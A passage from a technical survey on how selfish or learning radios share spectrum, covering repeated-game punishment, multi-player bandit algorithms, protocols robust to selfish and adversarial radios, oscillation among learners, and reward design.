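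Cooperation also requires the networks to expect to meet again. If each round has some chance of being the last, that chance lowers δ, and a network that is about to leave can't be punished later for deviating. If everyone knows which round is last, cooperation fails in every round. Nobody can punish a deviation in the last round, so both networks spread then. Since they will spread in the last round whatever happens, threatening to do so can't deter a deviation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

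To agree on a split, the networks need to know one another's power and channel gains, and a selfish network might lie about them. Etkin and colleagues propose several checks. For example, if a network exaggerates how strongly it receives another's signal, the other can send a test message that would be readable only if the report were true. Other checks use test signals of random power, or compare the reported gains with possible positions of the transmitters. They show that, under certain assumptions about the gains or the fairness goal, lying brings no advantage in a dense network, where there are enough others to check the reports.

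### Punishment by mistake

If the networks can observe each other perfectly, the threat of punishment is enough, and they never have to carry it out. But suppose measurement noise has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a deviation in each round. Under grim trigger, the two networks would split the band for about 100 rounds on average and then spread forever, although neither had cheated. If punishment lasted only one round, they would spend about 1 per cent of their time spreading, and their average rate would be 3.80 instead of 3.83. Etkin and colleagues note that permanent punishment may be too strict when there are errors.

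Deterrence then depends on how much more likely punishment is after a deviation than after compliance. In the example with one round of punishment, a difference of about 4 percentage points is enough to deter a very patient network. A device that rarely detects deviations could therefore still deter them, provided its false alarms were rarer by that margin.

*Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) studies a case with much poorer information. Several users share a band in which an incumbent tolerates only a limited amount of interference. A measuring station broadcasts a distress signal when it measures too much total interference, but the users learn neither who caused the problem nor whether the measurement was right. Some policies punish an apparent deviation by having users transmit at full power for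 a period. In simulations, the throughput of these policies fell as errors became more frequent, even when the researchers chose the best length of punishment.

The alternative is for users to take turns. Each user calculates an urgency score for every user from the history of distress signals, and the user with the highest score transmits. Its score usually falls after a slot with no distress signal. If a signal arrives during its turn, the score stays high, so that user is likely to transmit again soon and the others wait longer. A user that transmits during someone else's turn makes a distress signal more likely, which would delay its own next turn. False alarms move turns from one user to another but don't waste the channel.

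Xiao and van der Schaar prove that no user gains by departing from this rule if the users are patient enough and a deviation makes the distress signal sufficiently more likely. Larger measurement errors require more patience. The scheme also fails when users interfere only weakly, because a user that transmits out of turn then gets a rate high enough to make deviating worthwhile. The users need to exchange information about their channels beforehand, and the whole rule is programmed into them.

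### Unequal networks

A network's threat to spread its power works only if spreading would hurt the other network. Etkin and colleagues show that no punishment can push a network below the rate it gets when everyone spreads, because it can secure at least that rate by spreading its own power, whatever the others do.

In two of their scenarios, one network has ten times the power of the other, and the strong network's signal is ten times as strong as the noise. An equal split of the band would give the strong network a rate of 2.20 and the weak one 0.79. In one scenario, both cross-gains are 1.1, and the strong network gets 2.53 if both networks spread, so it has no reason to accept half the band. It would accept a split that gave it more than about 61 per cent of the band. That would still leave the weak network with up to 0.71, compared with 0.12 if both spread.

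In the other scenario, the weak transmitter is close to the strong network's receiver, with a cross-gain of 10. If both networks spread, the strong one now gets only 0.93. Because the weak network can do this much harm, its threat to spread can enforce an equal split.

Etkin and colleagues also calculated how much such imbalances reduce the disadvantaged network's rate when the networks have equal power and the goal is a proportionally fair division. When the signal was a tenth as strong as the noise, that network lost at most about 5 per cent of its fair rate. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, it could lose 50 per cent, but only if the cross-gains were very unequal.

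The order of moves can matter too. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (2007) considers a primary device that chooses before a secondary one. If the two devices interfere strongly enough, this sequential game has equilibria in which they sometimes use separate parts of the band without any threat of punishment.

Grokop and Tse instead vary the number of links in each network. Links within a network cooperate, and each network chooses what fraction of its links transmit at once. A network with many links would mostly interfere with itself if all of them transmitted, so it has a selfish reason to activate only some. The fraction it activates depends on how quickly signals weaken with distance. If they weaken with the cube of distance and each transmission spans many other nodes, the smaller network activates all its links, while a rival with five times as many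 activates about 40 per cent. If signals weaken faster than the fourth power of distance, both networks activate only some of their links, and the result is close to cooperation.

### Learning agents in the power game

Research on learning in power games has mostly studied whether agents with little information can find an equilibrium. *Dynamic Power Allocation Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels* (2010) proves that they can when all transmitters send to the same receiver, even if each knows only its own channel and data rate. For separate receivers, *Distributed Algorithms for Complete and Partial Information Games on Interference Channels* (2016) uses Bayesian learning to find an approximate Nash equilibrium when each transmitter knows only the gain to its own receiver. Finding an equilibrium is a limited success in this game because it may be the one in which every transmitter spreads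 its power.

*Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control in Wireless Interference Networks* (Lu, Zhong and Gursoy, 2021) tested how deep Q-learning radios behave under different rewards. In the simulation, six transmitters shared two channels. In each time slot, a transmitter could stay silent or choose a channel and a power level, and it observed only how clear its own signal had been.

When all radios received the total data rate as their reward, they reached about 90 per cent of what a central planner with full knowledge of the channels achieved. This reward gave some radios a reason to stay silent or lower their power, and it led to the least fair division of the data rate. Rewarding each radio for its own rate lowered the total somewhat but made the division fairer. Lu and colleagues explain that all radios may then learn to transmit at full power, since none considers the harm to others.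 With a reward based on the logarithms of the rates, radios with good channels tended to use less power.

The modest loss under the selfish reward does not contradict Etkin and colleagues' findings. Each simulated radio could use only one channel at a time, so it could not spread its power over the whole band. A central computer also trained one network for all six radios, as in Naparstek and Cohen's system. When Lu and colleagues trained each radio separately, they rewarded it for the total rate rather than its own. Those radios found good policies for the original conditions but adapted poorly when the channels changed. The experiments therefore do not show whether separately trained, selfish radios would learn to split a band and punish deviations.

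Other learning systems are designed to avoid the conflict. *A Cooperative Q-learning Approach for Real-time Power Allocation in Femtocell Networks* (2013) describes small base stations that can either learn independently or share the part of their Q-tables that applies to their current state. According to the paper, independent learning may lead to oscillation. In *Power Control Based on Multi-Agent Deep Q Network for D2D Communication*, Shi, Koshimizu and colleagues (2025) trained devices that communicate directly with each other within a phone cell to reduce interference and raise the whole system's throughput. In simulation, the devices did better than conventional power control.

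## Bandit learners that compete for the best channels

In the contests so far, radios competed over how often they transmitted or how much power they used. Channels also differ in quality, for example because incumbents use some more than others, so radios compete for the best ones. Each radio has to learn which channels are best while other radios are searching too. The standard model for this is the multi-player bandit, in which every radio is a bandit learner.

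The model has K channels and M radios, with M no larger than K, and every radio transmits in every slot. Its reward is

reward = quality of the chosen channel in that slot × (1 − collision)

where "collision" is 1 if another radio picked the same channel and 0 if none did. In the simplest version, quality is also either 1 or 0, so a channel with a mean quality of 0.9 works in nine slots out of ten. Most studies assume that the mean qualities stay fixed and are the same for all radios.

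The radios do best as a group if they occupy the M best channels without colliding. Regret is the reward they lose compared with that outcome over a run of T slots:

regret = T × (sum of the M highest mean qualities) − total reward of all radios

With two radios and three channels of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the best possible total is 1.4 per slot. Some regret is unavoidable because the radios have to try poor channels to recognise them. Under a good algorithm, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots, T, so it roughly doubles when a run goes from a thousand slots to a million. If regret grows linearly with T, the radios keep losing about the same amount in every slot and never learn to share.

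### What a radio can observe

*Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2017) distinguishes three levels of observation. At the most informative level, a radio observes both the quality of its channel and whether it collided. At the next level, a radio checks the channel for incumbents before it transmits, so it always learns the quality but detects a collision only when the channel was free and its packet still failed.

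The radios with the least information observe only their own reward. Many cheap connected devices work this way. They transmit without listening first, then wait for an acknowledgement. If none arrives, the device cannot distinguish a bad channel from one that another device was using.

### The Selfish policy

Under an index policy, a radio gives each channel a score based on its own past results and picks the channel with the highest score. A common score is the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

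score = average reward + √(log t ÷ (2 × number of tries))

Here t is the number of the current slot. The second term is large for channels the radio has seldom tried, so the radio occasionally returns to them.

Besson and Kaufmann call a policy Selfish if every radio follows such a score as if it were alone. Each radio aims for its own best channel, but none breaks a common protocol. A collision counts as a reward of 0. If a radio collides in half of its attempts on a channel of quality 0.9, its average there falls to about 0.45, and a free channel of quality 0.5 looks better. The radios can therefore spread out using only their rewards, without knowing how many radios there are.

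Besson and Kaufmann simulated 2, 6 and 9 radios on nine channels with qualities from 0.1 to 0.9, repeating each case 1,000 times. The Selfish algorithm usually had lower regret than RhoRand, an established algorithm that uses more information.

*A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes a test of a single learner in a real network. Moy and Besson put a UCB learner on a device in Rennes, France, where it chose among three channels of a low-power network for connected devices. After only 129 transmissions, it did twice as well as devices that chose at random. The test did not show how several such learners would affect one another.

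In some of Besson and Kaufmann's simulations, the Selfish radios never learned to share. With three channels of quality 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they lost at least one packet per slot on average in 17 of 1,000 runs with two radios and in 11 of 1,000 runs with three radios. Such rare failures are easy to miss in average regret, so the researchers also plotted individual runs.

These runs used a refined score called kl-UCB. Failures are more common with the plain UCB score, and an example with two radios and two channels, of quality 0.9 and 0.1, shows why. Each radio first tries each channel once. With probability ½, they start on different channels and swap in the second slot. Suppose the good channel works both times and the bad one fails both times. The two radios now have identical records, so they compute identical scores, pick the same channel and collide. The collision adds the same failure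 to both records, so they make the same choice as each other in the next slot and collide again.

The probability of this start is ½ × 0.9² × 0.9², or 0.328, and 325 of 1,000 simulated runs failed. Besson and Kaufmann report these figures for their three-channel example, but their formula applies to two channels and gives 0.328 only when the channel qualities are 0.9 and 0.1. They conjecture that the risk falls as the number of channels and radios grows.

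Besson and Kaufmann found numerically that radios in this state kept colliding, but could not prove it. Boursier and Perchet later proved that Selfish can have linear regret. According to their survey, the proof applies to machines that calculate with infinite precision, and nobody has extended it to real computers.

### Ranks, musical chairs and random scores

Other protocols deliberately spread the radios across different channels. In RhoRand, each radio draws a random rank from 1 to M and tries to use the channel that holds that rank in its own list of scores. After a collision, it draws a new rank.

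A routine called musical chairs, which Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak introduced in 2016, is faster. A radio tries channels at random until it transmits without a collision, then stays on that channel even if others collide with it later. At least one channel is always free of other radios, so with K channels, a radio that is still searching finds a free one with probability at least 1/K in each slot. With ten channels, the chance that it is still searching after 100 slots is less than 1 in 30,000.

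Besson and Kaufmann's own algorithm, MCTopM, adds learning to this routine. A radio settles on one of the M channels with its highest scores and leaves only when that channel drops out of the top M. Besson and Kaufmann prove that MCTopM's regret grows logarithmically with time. When nine radios shared nine channels in simulation, its regret stopped growing, while Selfish and RhoRand had large regret. However, MCTopM requires the number of radios as an input, and the radios must check channels before transmitting.

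*A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits* (Trinh and Combes, 2021) keeps the Selfish policy but adds a small random number to each score. Each radio draws its own numbers, so two radios with the same record can still choose differently. The random number is divided by the slot number, t, so it soon becomes too small to disturb what the radio has learned. Trinh and Combes tested two radios on channels of quality 0.9 and 0.1 for 10,000 slots. Almost 200 of 500 runs failed without the random number, and none failed with it.

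In most of Trinh and Combes's simulations, the randomised policy also had lower regret than rival algorithms that used only rewards, even though the rivals knew more about the channels beforehand. In one case its regret was 200 times smaller. When radios joined and left at random times, it achieved 91 to 97 per cent of the best possible reward, compared with 69 to 90 per cent for musical chairs. They could not prove a limit on its regret with several radios. All radios in their experiments used the same policy, so it was not tested against a radio designed to exploit it.

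### Sending messages by colliding

Radios without a channel for messages can still communicate if they can observe collisions. In *SIC-MMAB* (2018), an algorithm by Boursier and Perchet, radios collide on purpose. They first find separate channels by musical chairs. Then they move through the channels in a fixed order that makes each pair collide at a predictable time. From these collisions, each radio works out how many others there are and its own rank.

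After that, the radios alternate between testing channels and sharing their results. Each radio has its own channel for receiving messages. To send a 1, the sender transmits on the receiver's channel and causes a collision, and to send a 0 it stays on its own channel. For example, a radio reports five successes (101 in binary) by colliding, staying away and colliding again. Ten slots can encode any number up to 1,023. The radios learn the channel qualities, but the researchers programmed the code and the timetable.

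Two earlier proofs, one by Besson and Kaufmann, had seemed to show that M radios without a central controller must have about M times as much regret as radios with one. Boursier and Perchet's algorithm contradicts both results. Apart from the regret added by setting up and exchanging messages, its regret is within a constant factor of the best a central controller could achieve. The earlier proofs had left out the information that radios can gain from collisions.

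Boursier and Perchet describe their method as "hacking" the model. It works only if all radios start at the same moment and keep to the same timetable, a condition they consider unrealistic. Sending the messages also reduces performance, and this loss grows with the cube of the number of radios, so it can outweigh the benefit in a large network.

Signalling by collision is slower when a radio observes only its reward, because a failure may be due to a bad channel rather than a collision. If the channel qualities are fixed, the sender can keep colliding with the receiver until a bad channel is unlikely to explain so many failures in a row.

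Repetition does not work reliably if channel qualities can change arbitrarily, because a channel may stay bad for any length of time. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that regret in this case must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even with two radios. Gan (2026) disproved this in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, with a strategy whose regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A run four times as long therefore has about twice the regret.

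In this strategy, the receiver draws conclusions only from its successes, which prove that the sender stayed off its channel. Bad channels can delay a message for a long time, but the radios lose little reward during the delay because little was available. The result applies only to cooperative radios with a common clock and numbers assigned in advance. Channel quality may vary in any way that doesn't depend on what the radios do.

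### How a selfish radio can exploit the others

A selfish radio can abuse such messages. It could report that the best channel is poor so that the others leave that channel free. It could also, without revealing itself, alter another radio's report by adding collisions to it.

*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) examines how to protect a common protocol against a selfish radio. Most earlier work on hostile radios dealt with jammers, which call for the opposite response. When a jammer blocks the best channel, the other radios should leave to avoid wasting transmissions. A selfish radio can exploit this by posing as a jammer, transmitting on the best channel in every slot until the others leave and it has the channel almost to itself. To deter it, the others have to keep transmitting there, though against a real jammer those transmissions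 would be wasted.

The protocol also has to be fair, because otherwise radios have a reason to fight over their places in it. Suppose two radios share channels of quality 0.9 and 0.5. If musical chairs assigns each a permanent channel, one earns 0.9 per slot and the other 0.5, so a selfish radio gains by rigging the assignment. First come, first served has a similar flaw, because a radio can stop testing channels early and claim one before the others are ready. It might pick the wrong channel, but the risk is small compared with the likely gain. If the radios instead alternate between the two channels, each earns 0.7 on average, whichever channel it starts on.

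### Protocols that withstand a selfish radio

Boursier and Perchet build such a rotation into an algorithm for radios that can check a channel's quality before transmitting. The radios first transmit at random and use how often they collide to estimate how many others there are. They then use musical chairs to assign ranks. Each radio moves through the M channels it considers best, starting at a position set by its rank. When it reaches the last of these channels, it sometimes tests another one instead. The radios do not collide if their lists agree.

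Once the radios have learned the channels, a selfish radio can hardly gain by leaving the rotation. In any slot, the other M − 1 radios occupy all but one of the M best channels, and the rotation already assigns the selfish radio the remaining one. In the example with two radios, a selfish radio that stays on the better channel collides with the other radio in half of all slots, so it earns 0.45 per slot instead of 0.7. The other radio's reward falls from 0.7 to 0.25, so the selfish radio loses about 0.56 units of reward for every unit the other radio loses.

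For this algorithm, Boursier and Perchet prove that regret is logarithmic and that no radio can gain more than an amount proportional to log T by deviating. Following the algorithm is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the possible gain per slot shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. They also prove that, apart from the same small margin, a radio cannot greatly harm another without a comparable loss to itself. These guarantees hold even if the selfish radio knows all channel qualities from the start. They require the mean qualities to be fixed and the same for every radio. They also require that only one radio is selfish, unless the others know the number of radios in advance.

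If radios can always observe collisions, they can also protect their messages. The receiver repeats each message to the sender, which compares it with the original. A selfish radio can cause a collision to turn a 0 into a 1 but cannot turn a 1 into a 0, so it cannot undo its change when the receiver repeats the message. Two radios act as leaders and check each other's information. They discard the highest and lowest estimates for each channel to limit the effect of false reports.

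If the radios detect interference, they begin a permanent collective punishment, which deters deviation for the same reason that grim trigger does in the power game.

A badly designed punishment can leave the offender better off than cooperating did. Suppose three radios share ten channels, the best three of which have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so that each radio earns 0.6 on average by cooperating. If two of them punish the third by transmitting on channels chosen uniformly at random, they both miss the best channel in 81 per cent of slots. The offender can stay on that channel and earn 0.73, up from 0.6. Boursier and Perchet therefore have the punishers transmit more often on better channels. If each punisher uses the best channel in at least 27 per cent of slots, the offender earns no more than about 0.49 there, and similar minimums for the other channels limit it to the same level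 on those.

With three or more radios, this algorithm is also an approximate equilibrium, and its regret is close to what a central controller could achieve. Misreporting is harder to prevent when a channel's quality differs from radio to radio, because a radio can then act as if only its best channel were useful. A protocol designed to maximise total reward will give it that channel, even if another radio would lose more without it. Boursier and Perchet prove that, in this case, no algorithm can both achieve the highest total reward and withstand selfish radios. They instead use a less efficient method in which the radios take turns choosing first, and they can enforce it only if the qualities differ little between radios.

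### Attackers that do not want the channel

Protections against selfish radios ensure that a radio gains nothing by deviating, which does not deter an attacker willing to receive no reward. In *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions*, Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues (2022) prove that a single attacker can cause linear regret in several well-known algorithms, including musical chairs, SIC-MMAB and Boursier and Perchet's algorithm with collective punishment. The number of collisions the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of time slots, T, so over a long run it attacks in a negligible share of them. Permanent punishment is a weakness here because an attacker only has to trigger it once to do lasting damage.

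Mahesh and colleagues propose an alternative in which radios that detect interference test the channels again for a limited period and then resume sharing them. The regret grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. If the radios cannot distinguish an attacker's collisions from their own, they must be told beforehand how many of them there are and how they are ranked. *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends this work to cases where a channel's quality differs from radio to radio.

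### Why rewards alone are not enough

All of Boursier and Perchet's robust algorithms require more information than the reward. If rewards are all that the radios observe, no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than T for every set of channels and also be an approximate equilibrium in which the gain from deviating grows more slowly than T. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the cooperative radios:

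1. There are M radios. One of them is selfish and transmits on the best channel in every slot.
2. There are only M − 1 radios, all cooperative, and that same channel never works.

A cooperative radio that tries this channel always gets 0 in both situations. Its results on the other channels are also the same, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second situation, the radios must avoid the dead channel in almost all slots to keep regret low. They therefore avoid it as often in the first situation, where it is the best channel, and the selfish radio has it nearly to itself. Under the common protocol, at most one radio could have had that channel all the time, so at least one other radio gains by deviating.

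With two radios and channels of quality 0.9 and 0.5, the selfish radio gets an average reward of nearly 0.9 per slot, instead of the 0.7 it would get if the radios shared the channels equally, and the other gets 0.5. The total is still about 1.4, so the group's regret hardly changes even though one radio has permanently taken the better channel. But if both radios tried to keep that channel, they would collide in every slot and get no reward.

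The theorem allows for a selfish radio that already knows which channel is best. Boursier and Perchet say a similar result holds for a selfish radio that commits to a random channel, if the best channel is K times as good as the second best. They leave open whether a robust algorithm could exist if selfish radios were limited to reasonable learning strategies.

In a later model by Xu and colleagues, described in the survey by Boursier and Perchet, colliding radios split the reward unevenly instead of losing it. Selfish radios may then be unable to reach the highest total reward, so the algorithm aims for the Nash equilibrium, and regret is measured against that. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025) finds a large loss of total reward when all players explore selfishly. They collide and learn about the options more slowly than under the best joint plan, which sends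 them to different options from the start. The paper concludes that selfish players need incentives to coordinate their search.

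## Learners that keep undoing one another's choices

Two radios that both change channels after every collision can keep colliding indefinitely, even when there are enough channels for both. As with the Selfish bandit policy, the radios have the same information and respond to it in the same way.

Randomness can separate the two radios. If each moves after a collision with probability p, they end up on different channels when one moves and the other stays, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This never happens at p = 1. At p = ½ it happens half the time, so the radios take two slots on average to separate, and at p = 0.1 they take between five and six. A random delay has a similar effect. If each radio waits between one and ten slots before moving, they move together only when they draw the same number, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise one leaves first, and the other stays because its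 packets now arrive.

With more radios, the right amount of randomness depends on how many there are. If ten radios are split six and four between two channels, and the radios on each channel share its capacity equally, only one has to move to even the split. If each of the six moves with probability ½, three move on average, which leaves a worse split of three and seven. A probability of 1/6 would move one on average, but to use it, a radio has to have a count of the radios on each channel.

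Another remedy is slower learning, which makes a radio respond to an average of many results instead of the latest one. This doesn't help two radios that have identical records and choose without randomness, because their averages stay identical. But if they choose partly at random, a radio that happens to succeed on one channel has time to build up a good record there before a few collisions make it switch.

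The radios could also take turns. If only one may move at a time, the switching in the two-radio example ends after a single move. With more complicated interference, taking turns may not be enough, as in Leshem and Zehavi's ring of three networks, where the switching never stopped.

### When moves made in turn must end

Taking turns is guaranteed to stop learners from undoing one another's choices if they are playing a potential game. In a potential game, each combination of the players' choices has a single number, and when one player changes its choice, that number changes by the same amount as the player's own payoff or cost.

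One example is a channel game in which any two radios on the same channel interfere with each other equally, and each radio chooses its channel to minimize its own interference. The number in this case is the total interference between all pairs of radios that share a channel. If a radio changes channels and reduces its own interference by three units, the total also falls by three, because the move affects only the pairs that include that radio. There are finitely many ways to assign the channels, so the total cannot keep falling, and the moves must end at a Nash equilibrium.

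Leshem and Zehavi's ring has no such number because interference there runs only one way, so a network that improves its own position can harm a neighbour that has no effect on it. The two colliding radios are in a potential game, but they can still oscillate if they move at the same time, since each move is an improvement only if the other radio stays put.

The equilibrium may also be a poor one. Suppose four networks sit at the corners of a square and have two channels to choose from, and each picks up interference only from its two nearest neighbours. If each diagonal pair has its own channel, no network suffers interference. But if the two networks on the left share channel 1 and the two on the right share channel 2, each has one interfering neighbour. A network that switched channels would still have one, so none gains by switching.

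### Two learners on two channels

Li (2009), in *Multi-agent Q-Learning of Channel Selection in Multi-user Cognitive Radio Systems*, studied whether learning radios could separate without taking turns. Two simulated radios chose between two channels that no incumbent was using. Each earned a fixed reward for a clear transmission and nothing for a collision, and it kept one Q value for each channel. It did not know the other radio's rewards or strategy. It chose at random according to

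probability of channel 1 = e^(Q₁/γ) ÷ (e^(Q₁/γ) + e^(Q₂/γ))

Here γ is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is, not a discount factor. If one channel's value is 0.1 higher than the other's, the radio picks that channel 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 55 per cent at 0.5.

In one simulated run, at a temperature of 0.1, both radios at first preferred channel 1, but one soon switched to channel 2. Li considered the learning complete when one radio chose channel 1 more than 95 per cent of the time and the other less than 5 per cent. The radios reached that point sooner with a lower temperature or a higher initial learning rate.

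Li also gives a proof that the learning always converges, but its main step requires every reward to be less than twice the temperature. If all rewards are 1, the temperature must be above 0.5. At such temperatures the radios can settle only on choosing each channel half the time, so they collide in half of all slots. Li tries to extend the proof to lower temperatures by rescaling the rewards, but this fails because the radios' behaviour depends on the ratio of reward to temperature, which the rescaling changes. The evidence that the radios settle on separate channels therefore comes from the simulations.

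In those simulations the learning rate shrank towards zero, but real radios have to keep learning because other users come and go. When Li kept the learning rate at or above 0.4 and the probability of exploring at or above 0.2, the radios' choices fluctuated substantially. At a learning rate of 0.4, one collision cuts a channel's value from 1 to 0.6, and a second cuts it to 0.36. At a rate of 0.001, one collision would cut it only to 0.999. A high rate lets a radio adapt quickly but also makes it abandon a good channel after a few chance collisions.

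### Keeping still while others learn

Power settings can cause the same trouble. Tondwalkar and Kwasinski (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Uncoordinated Cognitive Radios Resource Allocation*, simulated two learning radios that shared a band with an incumbent network. Each could stay silent or use one of 13 power levels. The radios could reduce throughput on the nearest incumbent links by up to 5 per cent. If either radio caused a greater loss, both received no reward. The radios shared one bit, indicating whether they had kept to the limit.

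A radio could therefore choose an acceptable power level and still receive no reward because the other was trying a high one. In one run with ordinary deep Q-learning, this happened so often that all of one radio's Q values shrank towards zero and fluctuated there. The radio could no longer distinguish good options from bad ones, and its final policy was to choose almost at random among four of the options.

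Tondwalkar and Kwasinski's remedy adapts a table-based algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel that divides learning into phases. Within a phase, each radio keeps to one power level except in the 15 per cent of steps when it draws a level at random, so the other radio can measure its own options under nearly stable conditions. At the end of the phase, the radio lists the levels whose Q values are close to the best. It keeps its current level with probability 0.35 and otherwise picks one from the list at random. This "inertia" produces a kind of turn-taking by chance, because after nearly half of the phases one radio picks again while the other keeps its level.

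Over 100 random layouts, ordinary deep Q-learning found the best pair of power levels in 55 or 56 per cent of runs, depending on a technical setting. Its total throughput was on average 7 to 9 per cent below the best possible. The modified method found the best pair in 69 per cent of runs, and its average shortfall was 2.5 per cent. These success rates don't measure oscillation directly, since some unsuccessful runs may have settled on an inferior pair.

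In these tests, both radios received the total throughput as their reward, so there was a single best answer for comparison. When Tondwalkar and Kwasinski instead rewarded each radio for its own throughput, the modified method found the best pair about as often, but the average difference rose to 4 per cent. In some layouts, both radios had raised their power and interfered with each other.

The success rate rose to 99 per cent in a later paper by Tondwalkar and Kwasinski (2022), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed and Uncoordinated Cognitive Radios Resource Allocation*, which also used a shared reward. The radios made four short attempts from different random starting points, then continued from the best one and learned for 1,500 phases. That is more than nine million steps if each phase lasted 6,250 steps, as in the paper's main comparison, yet there were only 196 combinations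 of power levels to choose from. The paper's proof of convergence requires unlimited learning time and a low enough rate of experimentation.

### Wi-Fi networks that change channel and power

Neighbouring Wi-Fi networks usually have different owners and no common controller. In *Implications of Decentralized Q-learning Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks*, Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues (2017) simulated four such networks close together, each able to use either of two channels at any of four power levels. Each network learned which of the eight combinations gave it the most throughput, without any information about the others.

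After the early learning period, the networks' combined throughput averaged 903 megabits per second, or 80 per cent of the highest possible total. Reaching that maximum would require two networks to use minimum power for the benefit of the others, which selfish learners have no incentive to do. The average was about 1 per cent higher than the total under the proportionally fair arrangement, in which all four networks use full power, with two on each channel. But each network's throughput swung widely between good and poor as its neighbours changed their settings.

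The learning settings are a more likely cause of the swings than the lack of a Nash equilibrium, which is the explanation Wilhelmi and colleagues give. In their model, the fair arrangement appears to be a Nash equilibrium, because a network that changed channels would share the new one with two others instead of one, and reducing its power would only weaken its own signal. The highest total came with a learning rate of 1, at which each new result replaces the old estimate. Lower learning rates and less exploration reduced the swings but also lowered the total.

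*Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wilhelmi, Cano and colleagues, 2017) compared four bandit algorithms on a similar group of four networks with three channels, so two networks had to share. All four algorithms came close to the proportionally fair result on average. With three of them, the networks kept changing channels, so each one's throughput rose and fell. With Thompson sampling, each network mostly kept to one option, and its throughput was much steadier. This stability isn't always a good sign, since Thompson sampling let one or a few stations dominate in the single-channel experiments of Szczech and colleagues.

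The researchers then let only one network at a time choose a new option. Each network kept its choice until its next turn and judged it by its average throughput over that period. The swings became much smaller, and average throughput fell only slightly. The networks in the two-channel study had also chosen one after another, but all four chose in every round, so no choice lasted long enough for a network to test it against different choices by its neighbours.

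The benefit was less consistent when Wilhelmi and colleagues placed two, four, six or eight networks at random. All four algorithms did better than fixed settings with two or four networks, but EXP3 did worse than no learning with six or eight. Taking turns reduced the swings for every algorithm except Thompson sampling, but it lowered average throughput in almost all cases.

### Stable outcomes that starve one network

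Learners can also settle on an outcome that leaves one of them with almost no throughput. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs*, Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues (2018) let networks learn which channel to use, how much power to transmit with, and how strong another signal must be before they wait for it to end. In one simulation of two networks, the first had its access point closer to its user's device than the second did. When both learned selfishly, the first reached its highest possible throughput and the second got almost none. No settings available to the second network could make up for its neighbour's aggressive ones.

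The researchers then gave both networks the same reward, based on the throughput of whichever was worse off. This ended the starvation, but the better-placed network lost part of its throughput. Each network has to estimate its neighbours' throughput to calculate such a reward, and the researchers assumed in their simulation that these estimates were perfect.

A shared reward also has to cover the right networks. In another simulation, three networks stood in a row, and the middle one was disrupted only when both outer ones transmitted at once. Neither outer network interfered enough alone to count as its neighbour, so their rewards did not reflect its losses, and it was starved until all three shared a reward. But a shared reward can also cover too many networks. When Wilhelmi and colleagues gave one to two networks that did not interfere with each other, the reward depended on the weaker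 one's throughput. The stronger network could not learn which of its own options were good, and it kept switching between good and bad ones.

### Rewards based on an agent's own contribution

A reward can take other users into account and still tell an agent what its own choice has done. Hamdaoui, NoroozOliaee and colleagues, in *Coordinating Secondary-User Behaviors for Inelastic Traffic Reward Maximization in Large-Scale DSA Networks*, looked for such a reward in a simulation with 500 agents and ten bands. Each agent is a group of users that communicate on the same band. A band has 20 units of capacity and each agent needs 2, so it can satisfy up to ten agents, each of which then earns a reward of 2. If n agents use the band and n is above ten, each earns

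r(n) = 2 × e^(−2 × (2n − 20) ÷ 20)

This is 1.64 for 11 agents and less than 0.001 for 50.

When each agent learned from its own reward, the average reward repeatedly rose quickly and then crashed. An agent that finds an uncrowded band earns a high reward there and returns. Others do the same, and the band becomes crowded.

Hamdaoui and colleagues also tried rewarding every agent with the total earned by all 500. The average reward then rose steadily but slowly, because a single agent's choice has little effect on such a large total, which makes the total hard to learn from.

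They propose a "difference" reward, which is the total with the agent present minus the total without it. The terms for all other bands cancel out, which leaves

difference reward = n × r(n) − (n − 1) × r(n − 1)

If an eleventh agent joins a band of ten, it earns 1.64 for itself, far more than it would get on a very crowded band. But the band's total falls from 20 to 18, so the agent's difference reward is −2, and it learns to stay away. An agent needs information only from the others on its band to calculate this reward. Hamdaoui and colleagues report that the method reached high rewards quickly in both small and large systems.

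The difference reward turns the choice of band into a potential game. The total without an agent does not depend on what that agent does, so any move that increases its difference reward increases the overall total by the same amount. If agents take turns and move only when they gain, they must eventually settle.

Agents that learn from the difference reward may settle on a very unequal outcome. Every agent in the model has to use some band, and the total is highest when nine bands have ten agents each and the other 410 agents crowd onto the last one. Those 410 get practically nothing, but none has a reason to leave, because joining any other band would bring a difference reward of −2. Taking turns on the good bands would not raise the total, so this reward gives the agents no reason to do so.

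### Radars that learned to share

Experiments by Elliott and colleagues are evidence that independent learners do not have to disrupt one another. Each radar learned where to transmit within a 100-megahertz (MHz) band, and how wide a stretch to use, without exchanging messages or sharing training. The background traffic came from recordings made in two university buildings or from a simulator.

The study compared three main learning methods with a reactive rule called sense-and-avoid. A radar that follows this rule looks at the latest snapshot of the band and transmits on the widest free stretch. In all five test environments, a radar alone with the background traffic earned a higher average reward with this rule than with any of the learning methods.

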